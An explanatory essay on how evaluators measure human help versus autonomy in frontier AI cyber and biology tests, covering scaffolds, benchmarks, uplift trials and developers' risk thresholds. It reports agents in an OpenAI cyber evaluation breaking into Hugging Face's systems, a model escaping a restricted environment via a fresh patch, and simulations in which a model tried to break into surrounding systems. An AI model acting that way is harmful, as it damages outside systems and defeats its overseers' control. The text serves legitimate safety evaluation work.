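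When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding software instead of their simpler scaffold, it also reached the component stage for 20 flaws without any messages. Most of its apparent need for coaching may therefore have been an elicitation gap. Before evaluators conclude that a model depends on human help, they should check whether a better scaffold would produce the same result.

Evaluators can also vary only the starting information. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 serious flaws in web applications, with and without the public description of each flaw. A table in *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original results as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it, a difference of one flaw. The table also includes a later audit's estimate that repairs to the benchmark lowered one result from about 57.5% to 12.5%. Faults in a benchmark can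 therefore change a score far more than the help that evaluators are trying to measure.

Even a reliable gap between a model's scores with and without human help shows only the net effect of that help. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks alone and 45 with help, it may have gained 15 tasks, or gained 25 and lost 10 because the help distracted it. Comparing the results task by task separates these cases. The difference matters when developers decide whether to restrict a model, because an attacker can ignore advice that makes the model worse and keep the advice that works.

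### Counting help in bits

Evaluators can also estimate how much information a person has to supply at each step, as Google DeepMind did in its dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the right one of N equally likely options takes

bits = log₂ N

If a model lists eight leads and a person picks the right one, the person supplies 3 bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers that each halve the list. This assumes the model considers each lead equally likely to be right. If it already gives the right lead a 50% chance, the person adds only 1 bit.

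An evaluator can add up the bits of help a model needs over a task. A model that needs a person to choose among eight options at one step, four at another and two at a third needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits, while a model that completes the task alone needs none. This total gives more detail than a success rate, since two models that both fail alone may need very different amounts of help.

The total also indicates whether an attacker could replace the helper with repeated attempts. A model that guessed at all three steps would get them all right about once in 2⁶ = 64 attempts. An attacker who can fail unnoticed could make that many attempts, but if the model needed 20 bits of help, guessing would take about a million.

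Bits don't measure the work or knowledge needed to obtain the information, however. If each of the eight leads takes three working days to check, someone who checks them in turn would need 13 or 14 working days on average to reach the right one, while an expert might recognise it in a minute. If the right lead were not on the list, finding it unaided might take weeks of reading code, even though the expert could pass it on in one sentence.

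In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of what further training can bring out of a model, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that selecting among eight runs adds at most 3 bits of information. They also note that a mathematical problem with a single correct answer already determines that answer, so the answer strictly adds no information to the question, even if it is hard to work out.

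The same is true when the model already has source code that contains a flaw. An expert who points to the line adds no information beyond what is in the code, but may save the model the hardest part of the job. A low bit count therefore means that the helper could be brief, but not that a beginner could have given the same help.

### Help that benchmarks already contain

Many benchmarks supply much more than a goal and a working environment, yet evaluators often call a result autonomous because nobody stepped in during the run. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests often give a model more information than a bug hunter would have, such as an error report that names the faulty function. Its own benchmark leaves out such reports but still names the files to search and the type of flaw, which reveals that there is a flaw to find.

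*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators include or withhold each piece of information about a flaw. By default, the model does not get the patch (the code change that repaired the flaw), which Lee and Brumley do supply. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, gives the model the least information to start with. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model gets a goal on a real system and "is not told where to look or how to attack".

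The table compares the five tests. OpenAI presents many of its results as curves of performance against effort, so some entries have no single score. The FrontierCyber scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested both models on the same 226 challenges.

| Test | What the model receives | What it still has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Source code, description of the flaw, patch, debugging tools | Turn the flaw into an attack | Curve | 100% |
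| ExploitGym | Source code, description, an input that triggers the flaw | Turn the trigger into an attack | Curve | Curve, above Sol's |
| SEC-bench Pro | Source code, files to search, type of flaw, expected error | Find the flaw and trigger it | Curve | Curve |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI ran it | Access to a web application without its source code, general attack goals | Find a flaw and use it | Slightly above earlier models | Retired as saturated |
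| FrontierCyber | A goal on a real system | Find a way in and use it | 15% | 38% |

It is tempting to read the table as a scale on which Astra falls from 100% to 38% as the help runs out. The tests differ in too many other ways for that. GPT-5.5's results on V8 flaws, which three of the tests include, run in the opposite direction:

| Test (V8 flaws only) | Main help | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
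|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Description and patch | Running the attacker's code, with defences on | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Description and trigger | Running the attacker's code, with defences off | 27 of 185 (15%) |
| SEC-bench Pro | Files to search and type of flaw | Triggering the flaw | 49 of 103 (48%) |

GPT-5.5 did best on SEC-bench Pro, even though it had the least information there, because triggering a flaw is much easier than using it to take control. The limits also differed, with three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw on ExploitBench, one two-hour run on ExploitGym and one 90-minute run on SEC-bench Pro.

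The effect of defences alone can outweigh the effect of help. Across all of ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated those 120 tasks with the defences on, it succeeded in 21, given the same information. In FrontierCyber, the evaluators also switched off one of the main protections in a browser that Astra attacked.

Scores can also shift when a test's tasks change. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%). On the later set of 226, it solved 34 (15%) with the same kind of starting information. Irregular's difficulty ratings don't remove the problem, because Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard but only 30% of those rated Medium.

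A model may not use the help it receives. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 ExploitGym tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one in its instructions. Wang and colleagues count those 90 as failures because they want to compare how models exploit a given flaw. A developer asking what a model could do without being given a flaw should look closely at those 90 tasks, because the model found another flaw to exploit.

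A model can also find help on its own that another test would provide. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. It searched the software's public code history and found a patch that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, but that was not yet in the installed version. About five hours after the patch appeared, the model had turned it into a working attack. ExploitBench would have included the patch at the start, but here the model had to work out which change mattered.

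Evaluators can therefore measure the effect of starting information most cleanly within a single test, which ExploitGym already allows. They could run the same model on the same flaws with the description and trigger, with the description alone, and with neither, while keeping the defences, time limit and scoring fixed. The differences between the scores would show how much each piece of information helped that model.

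### What a report on assistance must record

When a person helps during the run, a report also has to describe the helper. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's long searches for software flaws took place within campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time", but gave neither the number of interventions nor the skill of the people who made them. A reader can't tell from this whether they stopped an occasional wasted run or chose every promising lead. To make a gap interpretable, a report should record

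- the helper's training, experience with this kind of target and any knowledge of the solution
- how often people with the same skills succeed at the task without the model
- the time the helper spent, including time spent reading the model's work without replying
- the wording and timing of every intervention, and what the model was doing just before it
- the rule for when the helper could step in, which evaluators should set before the test
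- the limits on time, tokens and attempts in the assisted and unassisted runs.

To estimate uplift, readers need to know how often people succeed without the model. The record should also include the time helpers spend reading, because a helper can contribute without writing much. For example, an expert who studies a plan for six hours and replies "carry on" has done checking that the model would otherwise have to do.

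A full log also lets evaluators test whether an intervention was necessary. They can restore the run to the moment before a hint and let the model continue without it. If the model succeeds in four of ten reruns, the hint made success more likely but was not essential. If it fails in all ten, the helper probably supplied something the model could not easily produce under those conditions.

Suppose two developers each report that human help raised a model's score by 45 points. In the first test, someone with no security training spent ten minutes telling the model to keep going whenever it stopped. A short script could do the same, so the model's autonomous score probably understates what an attacker could get from it. In the second test, a specialist spent two days studying the target and told the model where the flaw was. To match that assisted score, an attacker would need a comparable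 specialist or a model that could find the flaw itself.

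## Biological weapons: thresholds defined by help to people

In biology evaluations, the model mostly helps a person, whereas in the hacking tests described so far a person helps the model. A language model cannot do physical work, so developers worry mainly about a person who does that work and asks the model for advice. Evaluators therefore mainly measure assisted success and compare it with what people achieve without the model.

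### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, for known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain them and use them. It crosses the second, for new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. The table compares these with the levels set by OpenAI and Google.

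| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Tools available in 2023 |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
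| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production cycle without people | None given |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

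Only OpenAI's Critical level has a clause about a model acting without people. A model meets this clause if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full cycle of making a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention". The clause is one of two alternatives, so a model that always needs an expert's help could still reach the Critical level by meeting the other. The clause has some basis in existing research. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers have already shown that systems built on language models can plan and carry out physical experiments autonomously.

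Words such as "significantly" can be interpreted in many ways. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also referred to significant help for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and it revised the threshold the following month. The new version requires more of the model, although it also covers somewhat smaller catastrophes, comparable to COVID-19 rather than far worse.

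In June, Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the wording it had just dropped. The change in wording may therefore have affected the result, but it doesn't look like Anthropic moved the threshold to fit that result, because it had explained its interpretation before it released Mythos 5.

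### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift, the organisers of a trial recruit participants who resemble the actors in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet. If participants could choose their group, the keenest might all pick the model, and the trial would then measure keenness instead of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the control group gets the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. Graders then score everyone's work, ideally without knowing who had the model.

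The organisers can report the result as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer. It reports that those with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and that their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The ratio of those percentages is only about 3.4. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), since the study gives its confidence interval as one for an odds ratio.

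The difference is about 12 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 52% would be just as large, but the ratio would be only 1.3. If a threat model assumes a certain number of attempts, the difference is the more useful figure, because

extra successes = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

For 100 attempts, both rises mean 12 extra successes. But trial tasks are usually far easier than making a weapon. If only one real attempt in a thousand would succeed without a model, nobody should expect a model to add 12 percentage points, though it might still triple the rate. Neither the percentage-point rise nor the ratio necessarily carries over from trials to real attempts, so it makes sense to report both, along with the control group's score.

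### Planning trials

In the cheapest trials, participants only produce a written plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

In that trial, which Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

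| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it close enough that the company could not rule out needing stronger protections.

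That caution was justified because small changes in the scores could move the ratio a lot. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8. The average would have fallen that far if one control participant out of ten had scored 25 points lower. At the extremes of the margins in the table, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both lines.

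No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a difference of 80 percentage points, since a model could add at most 75 points to 25%. A developer that sets a line as a ratio should therefore check, once it has the control group's score, that a model could cross it.

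*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Amazon trial that separated the model's help in making a plan from its help in revising one. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. One group planned with the model from the start, and a second planned without it. A third planned without it on the first day, then revised the plan with the model on the second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

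The researchers decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed such an improvement only in the radiological domain, although experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. Both findings can be true because a plan can be good without being better than what similar people write using a search engine. The group without the model did not come back for a second day, so some of the improvement in revised plans could come from having more time.

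In November 2026, the AI company Reflection compared its model Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial with 20 participants, in which the difference between the models was not statistically significant and there was one significant outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help novices a great deal and by similar amounts.

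Comparing each model only with other available models could also hide a gradual change. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone, and each new model adds 5 points. After five models, they succeed 35% of the time, but each comparison would involve a difference of only 5 points, which a trial with 20 people would almost certainly fail to detect. A baseline fixed in the past, like the ones in the developers' thresholds, avoids this problem.

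### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work is the one that Anthropic supported and later described as ambiguous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled parts of the process for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used standard research materials.

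The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Neither group received written procedures or technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure of success, completion of all three core tasks, in advance.

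Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the model group succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

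So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, concludes that there was probably no large effect. That seems right for these models and participants, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

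Smaller laboratory studies are inconclusive. A 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room to improve. By contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible procedures for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

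### Why planning and laboratory results diverge

One explanation is that laboratory work takes skills that are hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Participants' ratings in the larger trial seem to support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

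Still, the theory doesn't fit all the results. Growing cells relies heavily on this kind of skill, yet novices did much better at it than the researchers had expected, with or without a model. Many of them failed at assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right fragments and chemicals. People who used models asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones, because the models often got these wrong.

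Scoring explains another part of the difference. A planning rubric gives credit for each good step, so Opus 4's group could average 63% even though every plan contained an error that might have ruined it. The laboratory trial's main measure gave no credit for partial progress. When Hong and colleagues counted progress step by step, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The two trials therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, models helped people make more progress but did not clearly help them succeed fully.

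Completing the whole task matters most for a capability threshold, but partial progress is still a warning. Someone who fails at the last step may succeed with another month or a better model. Eight weeks of four-hour sessions is a long trial, but it isn't much time for a determined attacker.

### The model's limits and the user's

One of the laboratory trial's authors notes in a post for METR (2026) that uplift trials measure a combination of the model's maximum capability and people's skill in using it. A null result therefore raises the elicitation problem again, because the novices may have failed to elicit what the model can do.

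Some evidence suggests that the participants were not very good at using the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Some hardly used the models. Novices may also fail to think of the right follow-up question.

However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply lead to more success. This evidence is fairly weak, because people who are struggling probably ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit. The errors in assembling DNA are better evidence that the models themselves fell short.

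Evaluators can separate the model's limits from the user's by letting the model do the same task alone. Anthropic did this in a trial for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Graders checked each one for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have made the whole procedure fail. Anthropic reports these averages:

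| Who wrote the procedure | Number of procedures | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group that had only the internet. But both groups fell well short of Anthropic's mark for notable performance, an average below 1.8 failures, and nobody produced a complete procedure. The biologists also did no better than the model on its own, so the assisted-autonomous gap was close to zero. Poor elicitation by the biologists therefore can't explain much of the shortfall, unless the model's solo setup was just as poor.

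The same test would be useful for novices, and organisers could also add a group whose members work beside someone skilled at using AI. If that group did much better, the ordinary novices' failures would reflect their lack of skill at using AI more than the model's limits.

Such failures should reassure a developer less the longer its conclusion has to hold. Real novices are also bad at prompting, so a trial of untrained people fairly represents what untrained people can do now. But people will get better at prompting, and an average doesn't show how well the few who are already good at it perform. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

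### ASL-3 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, without waiting for the laboratory trial, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The protections included classifiers, which are AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information about weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections.

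Anthropic had several reasons to act anyway. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it needed them, and said it might remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

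The policy in force at the time left Anthropic little choice, because it required the stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. For Opus 4, Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protections, ASL-4.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer that wants fewer restrictions. As with elicitation, the developer then gains nothing from weak testing and has to produce better evidence to avoid the safeguards.

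That evidence is expensive and slow to gather. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release. A developer that waited for such a trial to find a danger before building safeguards would be without them for months, so the METR post advises companies to have them ready beforehand.

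By then, the trial gave only weak support for lifting the protections. The top of its range, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the 2.8 figure was for the whole route to a weapon, while the trial's estimate was for a single typical task, with models that were already out of date. Anthropic did not lift the protections, and it promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them.

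Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but the model's ratio in the planning trial could have been as high as 4.4 if the margins are again taken at their extremes. The decision therefore rested largely on other evidence, such as the judgment of experts who found Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model. The standard for meeting the burden of proof, "sufficiently far below", had no number attached, and Anthropic decided for itself when a model met it.

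The same difficulty has recurred with the threshold for new weapons. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, points out that Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold depended mostly on people's judgements of the model, and that some of these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic held its judgement of another recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Under the 2025 rule, such uncertainty might have been enough to trigger the next level of protection.

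Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its verdicts suggest. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous requests can be hard to tell from ordinary research. Much of the burden falls on biologists with legitimate questions, who have no say in the decision. Better trials would help them too, because convincing evidence that a model is below the threshold would be the clearest reason for a developer to restore their access.

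## Cybersecurity: a threshold that requires success without people

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold describes what a model can do without human help, whereas its biology thresholds mostly describe what a model helps people do. Hacking needs no laboratory, so a model with a command line and a network connection can in principle carry out every step of an attack, and evaluators can test whether it succeeds alone. Read literally, the cybersecurity threshold excludes a model that could build a devastating attack only with an expert's help.

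### The wording of High and Critical

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this, for example, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with a fair amount of added protection, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

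Both examples involve automation, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that such wording could miss a large boost to human attackers. However, the definition introduces the examples with "including", so a model might also reach High in some other way. OpenAI seems to read the definition broadly, since its *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that High covers models that can build working exploits against well-defended systems and models that can "meaningfully assist with" complex, stealthy intrusions.

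The Critical level allows less human help. A model reaches it by meeting either an exploit condition, which covers finding and using unknown flaws, or an attack condition, which covers planning and carrying out whole attacks.

| Condition | Phrase | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | "tool-augmented model" | The model may use software tools | How much computing power it may use |
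| Exploit | "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about | How reliably they must work |
| Exploit | "of all severity levels" | The most serious flaws as well as minor ones | How many serious ones |
| Exploit | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Success against important, well-protected software in actual use | How many systems, and how well protected |
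| Exploit | "without human intervention" | Nobody helps | Whether correcting a mistake in the test counts as help |
| Attack | "devise and execute end-to-end" | The model plans the attack and carries it out | How often it must succeed |
| Attack | "novel strategies" | More than a repeat of a known attack | How new the strategy must be |
| Attack | "given only a high level desired goal" | People tell the model what they want, not how to get it | How specific the goal may be |

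The two conditions restrict human help at different points. "Without human intervention" most naturally refers to what people do while the model is working, and "given only a high level desired goal" refers to what they tell it at the start. Suppose an expert gives the model a ten-page guide to the weakest parts of a browser, then leaves it to work alone. On a literal reading, the model's exploit could meet the exploit condition, because nobody intervened after the model received the guide. The same run could not meet the attack condition, because the model received far more than a goal.

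A model can reach the Critical level in biology by enabling an expert to do the work, but the cyber level has no such alternative. OpenAI's description of the danger suggests why. It fears "catastrophe from unilateral actors" if a model can find and carry out complete exploits for all software. It considers new kinds of operation the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

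If a model still needs an expert's help, the scarcity of experts still partly limits how many exploits can be built. Suppose an expert needs 400 hours to build an exploit alone and 40 hours with a model. A group of five experts could then build ten times as many exploits, but its output would still depend on how many experts it could recruit. If the model needed no expert time, output would depend on computing power, and people without expertise could use it to build exploits too. The tenfold increase would still be dangerous, but it would fall under the High level in this framework.

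Independence also matters because the model itself could be the attacker. A model that can break into protected systems unaided might do so during training or testing, before any customer has access. This happened in July 2026, when agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

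### How Google and Anthropic treat the same risk

Google DeepMind defines its cyber level by uplift. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. The first version, in 2024, had separate levels for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations and for models that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks.

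If an expert working with a model finds a serious flaw much faster than the expert could alone, that is direct evidence about a threshold defined by uplift. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the model to succeed without people, because the expert may have done the part the model could not.

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and it has since responded to the risk by changing how it releases models. In June 2026, it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), an Anthropic product head said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. This approach lets a developer restrict a model without first determining whether it could carry out an attack without human help,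 but it leaves outsiders with no stated threshold for checking the decision.

### Supervised campaigns: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, so it then had to decide whether later models were Critical. It relied heavily on VulnLMP, an internal evaluation in which a model spends several days searching for flaws in widely used software, including browsers.

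OpenAI gave the model the software's source code and a research setup that could run many investigations at once. The model had to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a promising bug into an attack. A crash counted only as a lead, and stronger evidence required a result that OpenAI could reproduce and that a separate system confirmed posed a security threat.

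In April, GPT-5.5 produced credible leads in well-protected software. It sometimes gained limited control over how a program behaved, which is a building block of an exploit. It did not "independently produce" a full exploit chain, a series of exploits that together get an attacker through all of a target's defences. OpenAI counted these results as evidence that the model was High but not Critical.

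GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that Sol found leads with fewer tokens and gained limited control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could use only to crash the program. But Sol also failed to produce a full chain independently, and OpenAI reached the same verdict. OpenAI applied that verdict to the two smaller GPT-5.6 models as well, because they had done worse than Sol on related tests.

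People supervised and redirected both models' campaigns. This should make the failures stronger evidence that the models could not succeed alone, since a model that fails with help will usually fail without it. The models also had large computing budgets and automatic checks on their progress. But OpenAI did not describe the help, and the inference would be weaker if the help was slight or distracted the models.

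The word "independently" leaves open whether a full chain was possible with human help. Perhaps nobody obtained one from these campaigns, with or without help, in which case both models were below Critical even on a generous reading. But perhaps a person turned one of the leads into a full chain, or could have, in which case the verdict depends entirely on the rule that human help doesn't count. OpenAI also wrote that each model was "unable to produce functional critical severity exploits" in any of the tested projects in standard configurations. That favours the first possibility, but it describes what the model produced, not what a person could have done with its leads.

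The requirement to succeed without people matters because, by OpenAI's account, the models mainly lacked judgement about which leads deserved deep investment, how to turn crashes into control, and which bugs could do no more than stop a program. An experienced hacker can supply some of that judgement in a few words, for example by choosing the right lead from a list. With a skilled partner, the models may therefore have been much closer to a full exploit than their solo results suggest, although nobody published a test of this.

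Irregular, an outside evaluator, judged that GPT-5.5 gave significant help to novice and moderately skilled operators on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws. It also judged that the model could assist highly skilled operators and sometimes completed tasks requiring niche knowledge that most experts lack. OpenAI published this assessment alongside its own, but under the Critical definition, these findings were not a reason to move the model up a level.

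OpenAI's reasoning about the attack condition was less complete. GPT-5.5 had completed attacks in fourteen of OpenAI's fifteen simulated networks. OpenAI argued that the model could not yet devise and execute novel strategies against hardened targets, because its ability to find and exploit new flaws was limited. But an attack can be novel without using an unknown flaw. OpenAI's framework gives new methods of command and control, the means by which attackers direct machines they have taken over, as an example of a novel operation. A model that is poor at finding flaws could also combine stolen passwords and known weaknesses in a new way. The better reason to doubt that GPT-5.5 met the condition is that the simulated networks lacked many of the defences of real ones.

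OpenAI limited the initial release even though it had judged the model to be below Critical. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that the release began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. In its announcement, OpenAI said that Sol had failed to produce a full exploit for the browsers Chromium and Firefox "under the conditions tested", and added that benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. OpenAI estimated that the new safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models.

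### From "cannot rule out" to release

Six weeks after the preview of Sol, OpenAI could no longer give the same reassurance about its next model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a few days of internal tests on Astra, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The main steps were these:

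| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
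| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |

The two-week pause was a response to the break-in, in which Astra had no part, so it is not an example of a capability threshold stopping a training run. The threshold's clearest effect was on Astra's own workloads. OpenAI paused those that did not meet the new controls and began to monitor every use of the model with tools, not only its training and testing.

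OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. Even after the formal finding, OpenAI could argue that the controls it had built in August supplied the missing standard.

An outsider can't easily check that argument, because the framework contained no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still in progress. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Within about four weeks, the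 company had therefore designed the safeguards, chosen the standard for them and judged that they met it.

OpenAI's case for the safeguards covered risks from both human attackers and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

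The release restricted what customers could do with Astra more than who could use it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the testers who first got access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. It also warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

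### A test in which experts could not help

The strongest evidence that Astra could carry out attacks without human help came from a new test. OpenAI had retired VulnLMP and asked its own security experts to supervise long attempts on real targets, including a browser and an operating system kernel. The experts could monitor the attempts for safety and check results, but they could not give the model knowledge or ideas, or steer its research.

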